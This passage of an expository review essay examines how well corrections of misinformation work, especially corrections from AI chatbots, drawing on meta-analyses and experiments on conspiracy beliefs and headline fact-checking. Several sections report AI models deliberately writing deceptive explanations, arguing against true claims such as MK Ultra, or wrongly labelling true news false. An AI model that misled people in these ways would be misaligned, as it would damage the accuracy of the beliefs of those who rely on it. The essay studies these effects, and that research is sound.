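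They also took the funnel plots as a sign that the combined estimate was more valid. Studies showing weak corrections seemed to be missing from one set of results, and studies showing little remaining influence seemed to be missing from the other, but the combined plot looked roughly symmetrical. However, combining two plots that lean in opposite directions makes the result look more symmetrical even if the missing studies are still missing. The gaps instead suggest that both separate averages are too high, and therefore that the true effect of correcting science misinformation is somewhat below 0.39.

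*Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, an independent reanalysis, reproduced the main results but found that the combined effect became statistically significant under some other pooling methods. Given what the combined effect measures, its significance matters less than the separate estimates, which show that people moved only part of the way towards the truth.

Butler and colleagues found that 35% of 52 papers citing the meta-analysis used it as evidence that corrections do little or nothing about science misinformation. Chan and Albarracín checked the same papers and counted six, or about 12%.

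Results were more encouraging in a meta-analysis with a stricter comparison group. *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) pooled 76 studies of texts that state a misconception, say that it is wrong and explain the correct answer. The control groups also read about the science, but in texts that did not refute the misconception. The refutations still had a consistent advantage, and none of the 26 features the researchers examined, such as the topic or the readers' background, clearly changed it.

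| Meta-analysis | Misinformation | Corrected group compared with | Average effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan, Jones and colleagues | News reports, many invented | People who saw no correction | 1.14 to 1.33 |
| Chan, Jones and colleagues | The same | People who saw no misinformation | 0.75 to 1.06 still remaining |
| Walter and Murphy | Constructed by researchers | People who saw no correction | about 1.09 |
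| Walter and Murphy | From the real world | People who saw no correction | about 0.28 |
| Walter, Cohen and colleagues | Political claims | People who saw no fact check | 0.29 |
| Walter and Tukachinsky | Mixed | People who saw no misinformation | about 0.10 still remaining |
| Chan and Albarracín | Science | People who saw no correction | 0.39 |
| Chan and Albarracín | Science | Both comparisons combined | 0.11 |
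| Stasielowicz | Conspiracy theories | Control group | 0.16 |

### What researchers ask afterwards

A correction can convince people that a claim is false without undoing the impression the claim made. Someone who learns that a politician did not take a bribe may still think of them as dishonest. The Amsterdam thesis compared factual beliefs and attitudes directly and found that corrections did more to change beliefs than to improve negative attitudes. People had drawn wider conclusions from the misinformation, for example about someone's character, and corrections rarely mentioned those conclusions. A meta-analysis of attitudes will therefore tend to find smaller effects than one of factual beliefs.

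Stasielowicz found larger effects in studies that measured conspiracy belief with several questions instead of one. Less reliable measures produce more scattered scores, which shrinks the standardized effect. The observed effect is roughly the true effect multiplied by the square root of the measure's reliability, which ranges from 0 to 1. A true effect of 0.30 would appear as 0.28 if the reliability were 0.85, but as 0.19 if it were 0.4.

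Most of the conspiracy studies measured belief immediately after the intervention. This probably makes corrections look more effective than they are, since the effects of fact checks had largely faded within two weeks in two large experiments described in *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026).

### Nearly all the corrections were right

Almost all the studies in these averages tested corrections that were right. So the averages, like the backfire experiments, are evidence about *A* but not *W*, and a better pooling method would not change that.

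The invented stories are the best hint of how people would respond to wrong corrections. Readers who learn that the warehouse closet was empty can't check, because the warehouse is invented. If the researchers had swapped the two statements, so that the closet was empty in the first report and full of paint in the second, many readers would presumably still have accepted the second report. That would have been reasonable, since later reports of a fire are usually more accurate. Still, some of the largest effects come from situations in which people could not have judged whether the correction was right.

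Many of the features that make corrections persuasive have little to do with accuracy. A wrong correction can be detailed, coherent and agreeable to its audience, and can offer another explanation of what happened. An AI can easily write corrections with all these features. The source may not need to be human, either. The American Psychological Association's statement cites evidence that corrections on social media worked equally well whether they seemed to come from an algorithm or from another user.

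### Warnings about true information

A few researchers did test wrong warnings before chatbots became common. In *Fake Claims of Fake News* (2021), the political scientist Melanie Freeze and colleagues studied how people respond to a warning that a news report they have just read contained misinformation. Valid warnings helped people discard the false details, though only weakly. When the report was accurate, the warning made people find it less credible and discard true information. Freeze and colleagues call this the "tainted truth" effect, a term from research on eyewitness memory.

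Wrong warnings moved people away from the truth, so *W* in the earlier formula was above zero. Valid warnings helped only a little, which gives no sign of a large truth advantage. However, these were general warnings about a report, with no argument about any particular detail, so readers had little to evaluate except whether to trust the person giving the warning. A chatbot that explains its reasons gives people more to check, but those reasons can also mislead them.

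Even an accurate correction can do some harm if it makes people suspicious of everything else. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, found this added suspicion in their survey experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, mentioned earlier. The formula for the average gain omits this harm because it covers only the claims that someone corrects.

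General warnings could do a lot of harm, because most people see far more true news than false. Suppose someone reads 950 true stories and 50 false ones, and a general warning lowers the share they believe of each by 4 percentage points. They would reject 2 more false stories and 38 more true ones. Their discernment would not change, but they would judge 36 fewer stories correctly.

People may already doubt too much. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. Participants were good at telling true news from false, rating true news as more accurate by 1.12. But they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32.

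Researchers can easily check for this kind of harm by adding some true claims to the questionnaire. Studies of psychological inoculation, which teaches people about misleading tactics before they meet them, often include true claims. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies, found that 31 measured belief in misinformation, 26 measured belief in real information, and only 12 reported how well people told the two apart.

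## The view that people are moved by the evidence an AI gives

Most human-written corrections move readers only part of the way towards the truth. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who ran the best-known chatbot experiments, suspect that such corrections are too general. Someone who has spent years reading about the Kennedy assassination has particular reasons for doubting the official account, and a fact sheet for the general public won't address most of them. Committed believers also tend to know more about the subject than the sceptics who argue with them. A chatbot can reply to the reasons each person gives.

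Pennycook told MIT's Sloan School of Management that evidence matters much more than he and his colleagues had thought, "so long as it is actually related to people's beliefs". He disagrees with an older view that people believe conspiracy theories because the theories meet psychological needs, such as a wish for certainty or to feel special, and that counterevidence can do little to change beliefs that meet such needs.

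This view rests on a broader claim, which the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has defended for years, that people are much less gullible than most of us assume. In the chemtrails paper, Costello and colleagues reason that people recognise strong arguments and find them more persuasive than weak ones, which may partly explain why the public is so hard to persuade.

Even if people are moved by evidence, AI corrections favour the truth only if true claims have better evidence behind them than false ones and the AI reports that evidence honestly. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand left open whether AI would persuade people of falsehoods just as effectively, and they pointed out that a model free to lie might produce more compelling arguments.

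### How the 2024 experiments worked

In the first experiment in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello and colleagues asked Americans online to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence or events that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo summarised each theory in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence that the sentence was true from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers dropped people who had not named a genuine conspiracy theory, who rated theirs below 50, or who said the AI had summarised it wrongly, which left 774 participants.

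A random 60% of these people then discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo. The model had their description, reasons and rating, and instructions to persuade them that the theory was unsupported. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. Each conversation had three rounds and took a little over eight minutes on average, and the AI's replies were often hundreds of words long. The other 40% had a conversation in the same format about the American medical system, cats and dogs, or firefighters. Everyone then rated the same sentence again.

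Belief fell by 21% among people who had discussed their conspiracy theory with the AI and by 1% in the control group. In the first group, 27% ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2% of the control group. One participant, who had asked about the Illuminati, told the AI that its answer was the first to make "real, logical, sense". In the second experiment, the researchers asked about conspiracy theories in more neutral words and disabled pasting, so that participants couldn't easily have another chatbot write their answers. The effect was 12.3 points, compared with 16.8 in the first experiment.

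The older view about psychological needs may still be partly right. People who called their theory extremely important to their worldview moved by only about 6 points. That estimate is uncertain, as the data are reasonably compatible with effects from 0.3 to 11.4 points (the 95% confidence interval).

People who trusted generative AI more also changed their minds more. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the evidence view, that only the arguments should matter. But someone who can't check a fact has to decide whether to believe whoever reports it, so the effects of trust and evidence are hard to separate.

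All these figures come from the paper as accepted in 2024, and the authors have since corrected their data. In 2026 *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which explains that the authors had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. Costello said that none of the conclusions would change, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Brendan Nyhan, of the original backfire study, told the site that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

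Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted the corrected data in September 2026 in the study's public archive, *Data from* (2024). One sample shrank from 774 to 748 people and the other from 1,553 to 1,346, but the average fall in belief is still about 20%. The exact effects may change slightly, but the main result still seems to hold.

### Was the AI telling the truth?

The researchers hired a professional fact-checker to assess 128 claims the AI made in example conversations about 11 kinds of conspiracy theory. The fact-checker rated 127 of them true, one misleading and none false, so participants were mostly hearing true things. A low error rate is still possible, because even if 2% of the AI's claims were false, a sample of this size would contain no false ones about 8% of the time. Checking claims one at a time also can't show whether the AI left out facts that favoured the theory.

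A few participants in the second experiment named real conspiracies, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret research into mind control. In these cases the AI had instructions to argue against the truth, so they are the study's only direct evidence about *W*, the harm done by a wrong correction. GPT-4 Turbo had rated how plausible each participant's theory was, and the effect of the conversation varied with that rating.

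| Plausibility of the theory | Share of participants | Effect on belief, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Highest (all real conspiracies) | 1.2% | Rose 6.5 points (not significant) |
| Second highest | 5.9% | Fell 5.5 points (not significant) |
| Lowest | 30.3% | Fell 16.3 points |

People who respond to the quality of the evidence should produce a pattern like this. But 1.2% of the sample is only about 19 people, and the confidence interval for them runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. The researchers also report that the effect on real conspiracies differed from the effect on the others by 20.6 points, with an interval from 8 to 33. It is hard to see how that estimate could be so precise when one of the two effects is so uncertain. Their statistical model may have assumed that scores varied no more in this group than in the rest of the sample.

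A bigger problem is that GPT-4 Turbo may have confirmed that MK Ultra happened. These participants would then have had no wrong correction to resist, and the result would reflect the model's accurate replies rather than the participants' judgement.

In the first experiment, participants also rated 15 well-known false conspiracy theories and three true ones. Belief in the false theories fell by about 3 points even when the AI had not discussed them. If people had become suspicious of everything, belief in the true ones should have fallen about as much. Instead, the gap between belief in the true and the false theories ended up 1.5 points wider than in the control group. The confidence interval just included zero, so this is only weak evidence against general suspicion.

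### Taking the evidence away

If evidence is what persuades people, an AI that offers none should fail. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues tested this by assigning 1,297 people to eight versions of the conversation with GPT-4. The AI still reduced belief when participants knew it was trying to change their minds, when the researchers asked them to debate it, when it kept its answers short, and when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade. The only version that had no effect was the one in which the AI tried to persuade people without presenting counterevidence.

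This is probably the best evidence for the view. Ben, the hypothetical participant who accepts whatever a chatbot tells him, would have changed his mind in that version too. Participants who felt persuaded also overwhelmingly credited the AI's focus on reasoning and evidence, although people aren't always good judges of what persuaded them. If the eight groups were about equal, each had roughly 160 people, so the experiment could have missed small differences between the versions that worked.

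Two other teams compared the conversation with a bare statement that the belief was wrong. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one such theory. Some discussed it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some chatted with the model about working from home, and some just read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. The discussion lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated chat and by 9.3 points more than the bare statement. The statement alone therefore lowered belief by about 4 points more than the unrelated chat, so most of the discussion's effect came from something else in the conversation.

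This comparison also makes it less likely that participants were only saying what the researchers wanted to hear, since the bare statement made the researchers' opinion plain but had much less effect. Among the 266 participants who viewed Jews unfavourably at the start, favourability towards Jews rose 7 points more after the conversations than in the control group, though there was no significant change across the whole sample.

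Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, found a similar advantage over a bare statement among 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The AI worked about equally well whether it tailored its response to people's values or concentrated on information.

Uko (2026) reports in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* that chatbots can also counter newer conspiracy theories, before they become deeply entrenched. In the experiment on the attempt to assassinate Trump, Costello and colleagues gave some control participants a fact sheet about the shooting and had others chat about an unrelated topic. People who discussed their own suspicions with the AI believed them less afterward than the control participants did, which fits the idea that evidence has to address a person's actual reasons.

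A conversation differs from a bare statement in its evidence, but it is also longer, responds to the person and has a tone. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) showed 304 people AI answers that varied in how confident they sounded and in how many facts, statistics and sources they contained. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Very confident answers also shifted beliefs, but they led fewer people to switch sides. So detail helps, as the evidence view predicts, but how the AI presents the same facts may affect how persuasive they are.

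### Changing who seems to be speaking

If people believe chatbots because they think of machines as knowledgeable and impartial, the same words should persuade them less when they seem to come from a person. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this with 955 people. All of them talked to GPT-4o, but the researchers told some it was an AI and others it was an expert. About half discussed a conspiracy theory, and the rest discussed another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by 10 points and belief in the other claims by 5. Neither the label nor a more human-sounding style made a significant difference.

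The deception worked only some of the time. Among people told they were talking to an expert, 45% later wrote about a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result. A more basic problem is that people might defer to an expert as readily as to an AI, in which case the two labels would work equally well even if nobody had weighed the evidence.

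*Artificial Influence* adds a comparison with a less authoritative source. The experiment involved 1,690 Americans with false or unsupported beliefs. Everyone in the treatment groups talked to ChatGPT, but they thought they were talking to ChatGPT, an expert, or a fellow survey respondent who disagreed with them. The experiment therefore compares labels, not the abilities of people and machines. *Artificial Influence* reports that the ChatGPT label was not significantly more effective than the fellow respondent label. This fits the view that people are moved by evidence, since a stranger has little authority to defer to. But the expert label was more effective than the fellow respondent label, so credentials seem to have had some effect.

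In a more recent experiment, the AI label was a disadvantage. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, recruited 554 people in the United States and Britain who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. They expected people to be more open to an AI because it can't look down on anyone for being wrong. Some participants knew they were talking to Claude Sonnet 4, while others thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To keep up the pretence, the researchers added delays and occasional spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours.

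Compared with an unrelated chat, the conversation lowered belief by 7.9 points under the AI label and by 13.8 points under the human label. Participants also saw the supposed human as more neutral and less threatening to their freedom to decide. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may be warier of AI on health, which affects them personally, or may have grown warier of AI in general since Boissin's experiment.

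Part of the gap may have arisen because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, about a third of those who otherwise qualified for the human-label group. The people who remained may have been unusually trusting. If the excluded people had not changed their minds at all, including them would have reduced the average fall under the human label from about 13 points to just under 9, compared with 7 under the AI label. If they had moved as much as the AI-label group did, the average fall under the human label would have been about 11 points, leaving a clearer gap.

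None of the three experiments found that people were more persuaded because they thought they were talking to a machine, so special faith in AI does not explain why the corrections work on these topics. But the last two experiments suggest that people consider who is speaking as well as what is said. This is consistent with the view that evidence persuades people, but not with the stronger view that only evidence does.

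### Reflection without new facts

Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, lowered belief in conspiracy theories without giving people any counterevidence. Participants all agreed at least moderately with a conspiracy theory at the start. One group talked to a chatbot that asked why they believed it and what doubts they had, but supplied no facts. Two other groups used no AI and wrote down either their doubts or their reasons for believing. Belief fell in all three groups, and the differences between them were not significant.

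This is hard to reconcile with *Just the Facts*, where an AI that presented no counterevidence had no effect. The difference may arise because Meyer and colleagues compared people's answers before and after the task, with no untreated control group. Regression to the mean could therefore explain some of the fall, but perhaps not all of it, because Costello and colleagues also selected believers and belief in their control groups fell by only 1% to 3%.

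The studies may also have tested different kinds of belief. Meyer and colleagues asked people to rate ready-made statements, which some participants may never have thought much about. In Costello's experiments, people chose a theory and explained it in their own words. They gave their reasons before the first rating, so any effect of writing them down should already have shown up in that rating, in both groups. None of Meyer's tasks had a significant effect among the most conspiracy-minded third of participants. In Costello's experiments, belief fell by about 9 points even among the most conspiracy-minded tenth. Perhaps reflection is enough to weaken a casual opinion, but changing a belief that someone can defend in detail takes counterevidence.

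Meyer and colleagues also had some people reflect on their doubts about ordinary food claims, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism. Belief in these claims fell about as much as belief in the conspiracy theories. Asking people to reconsider a belief may therefore make them less sure of it whether or not it is true, so a chatbot that invites doubt could also weaken accurate beliefs.

### Convincing evidence and true evidence

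Even if facts persuade people, false claims presented as facts might persuade them too. The AI in these experiments was almost always right, and *Just the Facts* compared evidence with no evidence, rather than true evidence with false.

How far a rebuttal ought to move someone depends on how easily the persuader could have produced it if the belief were true. Bayes' rule can express this in terms of odds:

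odds after = odds before × (chance of such a rebuttal if the belief is true / chance of such a rebuttal if it is false)

Someone who is 80% sure of a theory puts the odds that it is true at 4 to 1. If a persuader could find an equally impressive rebuttal for 90% of false theories but only 30% of true ones, hearing that rebuttal should lower the odds to 4 × 0.3/0.9, or about 1.33 to 1, leaving the person 57% sure. If the persuader could find one for 90% of theories whether they were true or false, the person should stay 80% sure, however good the rebuttal sounds.

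A stranger who can answer every point with names, dates and figures usually knows the subject, so it makes sense to find such answers persuasive. But a language model can also supply these details for a false position, so people could be as discerning as Mercier thinks and still be misled. True positions would keep an advantage only if false ones were harder to argue for even when the model could make up evidence. Costello and colleagues later tested whether this was so in the chemtrails study.

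## The view that people follow an AI's verdict even when it is wrong

People who ask a chatbot about a headline usually don't know whether it is true, and many won't check the answer. A fluent wrong verdict may persuade them about as well as a fluent right one, since both come with a clear answer, reasons and a confident tone. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, by Si, Goyal and colleagues, compared how well a language model's explanations and a search engine helped 80 crowdworkers check claims. According to the paper's subtitle, the models help "except when they are convincingly wrong".

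If people follow wrong corrections as readily as right ones, *W* should be about as large as *A*, whether they defer to the AI or believe its reasons. A verdict of "false" without reasons can help separate these two explanations, because it should persuade only people who defer. Several experiments have included true claims that an AI called false, so they can estimate *W* as well as *A*.

### ChatGPT as a fact-checker in 2023

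In March 2023, DeVerna and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines. For each headline, they had told ChatGPT 3.5 that they saw something claiming what the headline said, and asked whether it was likely to be true. About half of the participants were asked about sharing the headlines, and the rest about believing them. Among those asked about belief, 241 saw only the headlines, 247 also saw ChatGPT's answer below each one, and 261 could click to reveal it.

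| | ChatGPT said "true" | ChatGPT was unsure | ChatGPT said "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

ChatGPT was good at recognising false headlines but rarely confirmed true ones. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses the data, puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52% if "unsure" counts as a mistake.

Readers' discernment was 4.5 points lower with ChatGPT's answers than without them, though a difference of that size could be due to chance. Six headlines account for most of the fall. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.75 points, which lowered average belief across the 20 true headlines by about 2.6 points. Belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points, which raised average belief across the 20 false headlines by about 0.9 points. Readers may have taken "it is possible that"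 as a mild endorsement.

The 18 right corrections had no significant effect on belief, which is a problem for the view that people follow the AI. Ben, who accepts whatever a chatbot tells him, would have followed those too. But perhaps few participants believed the false headlines to begin with, since fact checks written by people hardly changed belief in them either. If *A* was about zero, ChatGPT's corrections did net harm even though 18 out of 22 were right. By the earlier formula, the average gain would be −(4/22) × 12.75, or about −2.3 points.

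This result rests on only four headlines, and other true headlines might have given a different one. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 6.9 to 18.7 points, but it mainly reflects differences between participants rather than between headlines.

The human-written fact checks raised discernment by 18 points, mostly by increasing belief in true headlines. This is not quite a fair test of ChatGPT's persuasiveness, because the human fact checks were all correct, opened with a plain verdict and included a judgment of whether the publisher was trustworthy, while ChatGPT confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines. DeVerna and colleagues also did not randomly assign people to human or ChatGPT fact checks, because they added the human ones in 2024 at the request of reviewers.

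Among participants who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's answers, belief in false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly labeled false was 29 points higher when people opened the answer than when they did not. This is weak evidence of ChatGPT's influence, because the comparison is largely between different kinds of people. About half of this group opened nearly all the answers, and the other half opened only seven or eight on average. People inclined to believe a headline may also be more likely to open the answer. The group as a whole had almost the same discernment as people who saw no fact checks.

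DeVerna told PsyPost that the study used a "now outdated" version of ChatGPT and only one response to each headline, and that results might differ with other models or in a real conversation.

### Wrong labels and wrong explanations

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI's verdict and could change their answer. Some saw only a label, such as "This is false", while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. About half the verdicts were wrong, but participants did not learn this until the end.

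Even without an explanation, wrong labels lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72 points and raised belief in false ones by 0.71. Adding a wrong explanation lowered belief in true headlines by a further 0.72 points and raised belief in false ones by a further 0.32. These figures appear to be differences between people who saw a wrong verdict and people who saw a right one, so they are probably larger than the change from people's first answers. Still, they suggest that people both defer to verdicts and respond to invented reasons.

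The earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing* (2024), also reports results for about 600 other people who rated trivia. Wrong labels changed their ratings more, lowering them by 2.57 points for true statements and raising them by 1.19 for false ones, and explanations had no significant additional effect. Danry and colleagues suggest that people have less invested in trivia and so need less persuading. This may also explain why bare statements had so little effect in the experiments on antisemitic conspiracy theories, where people started with a belief they endorsed. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* likewise found that true and false claims moved people about equally when they were initially unsure.

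People who trusted AI more were more easily misled by labels without explanations, but trust made no further difference to the effect of explanations. Participants who considered themselves well informed about a false headline were slightly more likely than others to believe it after a wrong explanation.

The paper's title refers to a different comparison, in which deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by an extra 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues had not planned this analysis, which measures the size of the change regardless of direction. People's first ratings tend to be on the correct side, so a wrong verdict gives them more room to change. In the earlier example, someone is 70% sure of a true claim and consults an AI that they know is right 90% of the time. A verdict of "false" should lower their confidence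 by 49 points, but a verdict of "true" should raise it by only 25. This gap arises even though they trust both verdicts equally, so the larger changes after deceptive explanations do not show that those explanations are better arguments.

How the researchers chose the explanations also limits the result. GPT-3 wrote five honest and five deceptive explanations for each of 40 headlines. The researchers ranked these by how closely they matched the headline and how little they repeated themselves, checked the best ones by hand, and kept one of each kind for 28 headlines. They wanted to test deceptive explanations at their best, so an ordinary GPT-3 mistake would probably have been less convincing.

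The honest explanations were often poor. For a true headline reporting that accused hate groups had received pandemic aid, the honest explanation cited an unrelated study of states' pandemic plans. One of the paper's trivia examples also seems to have its labels backwards. It treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels as deceptive the correct explanation that the box is bright orange. Stronger honest explanations might well have closed the gap with the deceptive ones.

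Readers did seem to notice some bad reasoning. One wrong explanation said that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, really had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza", on the grounds that it was launching a bus tour. People believed a false headline 0.35 points less when the explanation failed to support its verdict in this way than when the logic held, enough to cancel the average boost from adding an explanation. For true headlines, faulty logic made no significant difference. Each headline had only one wrong explanation, though, so the headlines with faulty explanations may have been less believable for other reasons.

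### Comparing right and wrong verdicts

In *Beyond Detection*, a 2026 conference paper, Han, Ma and colleagues tested ED2D, a system that makes its own mistakes. Two teams of AI agents based on GPT-4o debate whether a claim is true, looking up evidence on Wikipedia, and other agents judge the debate. ED2D correctly assessed 78% of 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked in the first half of 2025.

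The researchers then recruited 200 people and showed 100 of them claims that ED2D had judged correctly and the other 100 claims it had judged incorrectly. In each group, 25 people saw only the claims, 25 saw the claims with ED2D's verdict and debate, 25 saw them with the Snopes article, and 25 saw them with both. Everyone judged ten true and ten false claims and rated their belief in each from 1 to 7. The researchers warned them that some explanations might be AI-generated and unreliable, and paid a bonus for correct answers.

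| ED2D's verdict | Correct answers: claim only → with ED2D | Average belief: claim only → with ED2D |
|---|---|---|
| Right correction | 63.6% → 80.4% | 3.46 → 2.85 |
| Wrong correction | 68.8% → 52.0% | 4.28 → 2.95 |
| Right confirmation | 67.4% → 81.2% | 3.56 → 4.70 |
| Wrong confirmation | 59.6% → 42.0% | 3.80 → 4.44 |

Right corrections raised the share of correct answers by 16.8 points, and wrong corrections lowered it by the same amount, so there is no truth advantage on this measure (*A* = *W*). On the belief scale, wrong corrections had more than twice the effect, lowering belief by 1.33 points compared with 0.61 for right ones.

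But the result reverses if one considers how many answers each kind of correction could have changed. Without help, people got 36.4% of the false claims wrong and 68.8% of the true claims right. Right corrections reduced the errors on false claims by 16.8 points, which is 46% of those mistakes, while wrong corrections reversed only 24% of the correct answers on true claims. Many of the people who were right presumably knew something about the subject, while many of those who were wrong were probably guessing. Prior knowledge could give right corrections an advantage even if people can't tell good arguments from bad ones.

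These comparisons are all uncertain because each percentage comes from 25 people judging ten claims. If all 250 answers were independent, the margin of error for the truth advantage would be about 11 points in either direction. The actual margin is wider because each person gave ten of the answers.

The two cohorts also consisted of different people judging different claims, and the claims ED2D misclassified may be unusual. Belief in the true claims started higher in the second cohort, so it had more room to fall. The belief ratings also don't quite match the true-or-false judgments. In the first cohort, people who saw only the claims rated true and false ones almost equally (3.56 and 3.46), yet they judged 67% of the true claims to be true and only 36% of the false ones.

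An AI like this could still help people on average. Of the 253 claims that ED2D called false, 203 were false, so about 80% of its corrections were right. If *A* and *W* were both 16.8 points, the average gain would be about 10 points.

People also often don't follow the AI's verdict. ED2D was wrong about every claim shown to the second cohort, but people still got almost half of them right. In Wu and colleagues' fact-checking task, the AI was always right, but the share of correct answers rose only from 63% to 80%. Across this task and another on opinions, people moved away from the AI's position in 19% of cases. Some had misread that position, and people moved away from what they thought it was in 12% of cases.

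### A correct fact check beside a wrong one

Some of Han's participants saw ED2D's wrong verdict next to a correct Snopes article. They did better than people who saw only the claims, but worse than people who saw only the Snopes article.

| | Claim only | Wrong ED2D verdict | Correct Snopes article | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims judged correctly | 59.6% | 42.0% | 81.2% | 68.0% |
| True claims judged correctly | 68.8% | 52.0% | 82.8% | 75.6% |

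The AI's wrong verdict cancelled more than half the benefit of the Snopes article. For false claims, the article raised the share of correct answers by 21.6 points on its own, but by only 8.4 points with the wrong verdict beside it. For true claims, the gain fell from 14 points to 6.8.

Snopes still had somewhat more influence than ED2D. If people had given the two equal weight, the results might have fallen about halfway between those for each source alone, at roughly 62% for false claims and 67% for true ones. The actual results were 6 to 8 points higher. People may have recognised the better evidence or trusted professional fact-checkers more. With so few participants, the difference could also be due to chance.

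### Chatbots that search the web

The experiment in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) is the closest of these to how people now use chatbots. In it, 705 Americans rated their trust in recent political headlines from 1 to 5, discussed each one with a chatbot, and rated it again. The chatbots ran on GPT-5.1, searched the web, and opened with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable. Participants could ask as many questions as they liked.

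| Verdict | Change in trust, first study | Change in trust, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Right correction | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| Wrong correction | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| Right confirmation | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| Wrong confirmation | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Wrong corrections lowered trust slightly more than right ones. This may be because people trusted the true headlines, which the wrong corrections disputed, more to begin with, so the ratings had further to fall. Cliff's delta, which depends only on how often ratings from before the correction are higher or lower than ratings from after it, shows almost no difference. It was 0.37 for both kinds of correction in the first study, and 0.41 for right corrections and 0.42 for wrong ones in the second.

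Unlike ChatGPT in 2023, these chatbots persuaded people to distrust false headlines and trust true ones. He and colleagues suspect this was because their chatbots could search the web, the headlines were all recent, and people had a live conversation instead of reading a screenshot. The chatbots were also much more accurate, judging 80% to 91% of true headlines correctly, compared with ChatGPT's 15%. A verdict of "unverifiable" usually lowered trust in headlines, including false ones, whereas ChatGPT's vaguer uncertainty had raised belief in false ones. Telling readers plainly that a claim can't be verified may be safer than telling them it might be true.

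The researchers also gave the chatbots political leanings. One drew on left-leaning outlets such as the *Guardian* and the other on right-leaning ones such as Breitbart, and each was instructed to reflect its side's principles. Participants mostly noticed the leanings, but these made little difference to how far they followed the verdicts. The main exception was that true headlines unwelcome to a participant's own side gained less trust when the chatbot also seemed politically distant from the participant. He and colleagues suggest that people may think of AI as objective even when it has an obvious slant. Another possible explanation is that people found the evidence convincing, since nearly all the answers cited sources.

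The experiment had no group that rated the headlines twice without talking to a chatbot, so some of the change may have come from being asked again. But being asked again would not easily explain why trust moved in opposite directions depending on the verdict.

A harder problem is that the researchers did not choose which headlines the chatbots got wrong, and the same applies to ChatGPT in 2023 and to ED2D. An AI is most likely to make mistakes where the available evidence is misleading, and that evidence may mislead people too, so *W* could be larger for an AI's natural mistakes than for mistakes that researchers assign at random. Natural mistakes are the right ones to study for measuring how much harm chatbots do in practice, but they are less useful for finding out whether truth itself makes an argument more persuasive, because the claims behind the right and wrong verdicts differ in more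 than their truth.

### Doubting the truth and believing a falsehood

Wrong verdicts seem to be better at making people doubt something true than at making them believe something false.

| Experiment | Wrong correction | Wrong confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Danry and colleagues, label only (5-point scale) | −1.72 | +0.71 |
| Danry and colleagues, with explanation (5-point scale) | −2.44 | +1.03 |
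| Han and colleagues (7-point scale) | −1.33 | +0.64 |
| He and colleagues, first study (5-point scale) | −0.96 | +0.45 |
| He and colleagues, second study (5-point scale) | −1.02 | +0.27 |

In each row, the wrong correction had at least twice the effect of the wrong confirmation. But the share of correct answers that Han's participants gave fell by about 17 points in both cases, so the pattern may have more to do with how strongly people believe something than with which side they choose.

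The difference between true and false claims doesn't seem to come from how far belief in each could move. In Han's experiment, belief in the true claims could have fallen by 3.28 points and belief in the false claims could have risen by 3.20. A more likely explanation is that people are already too suspicious of true news, as Pfänder and Altay found, so a verdict of "false" often confirms a doubt they already have. Some of the false headlines were also hard to believe whatever the AI said, such as one in Danry's experiment about Elon Musk offering to buy Facebook and delete it.

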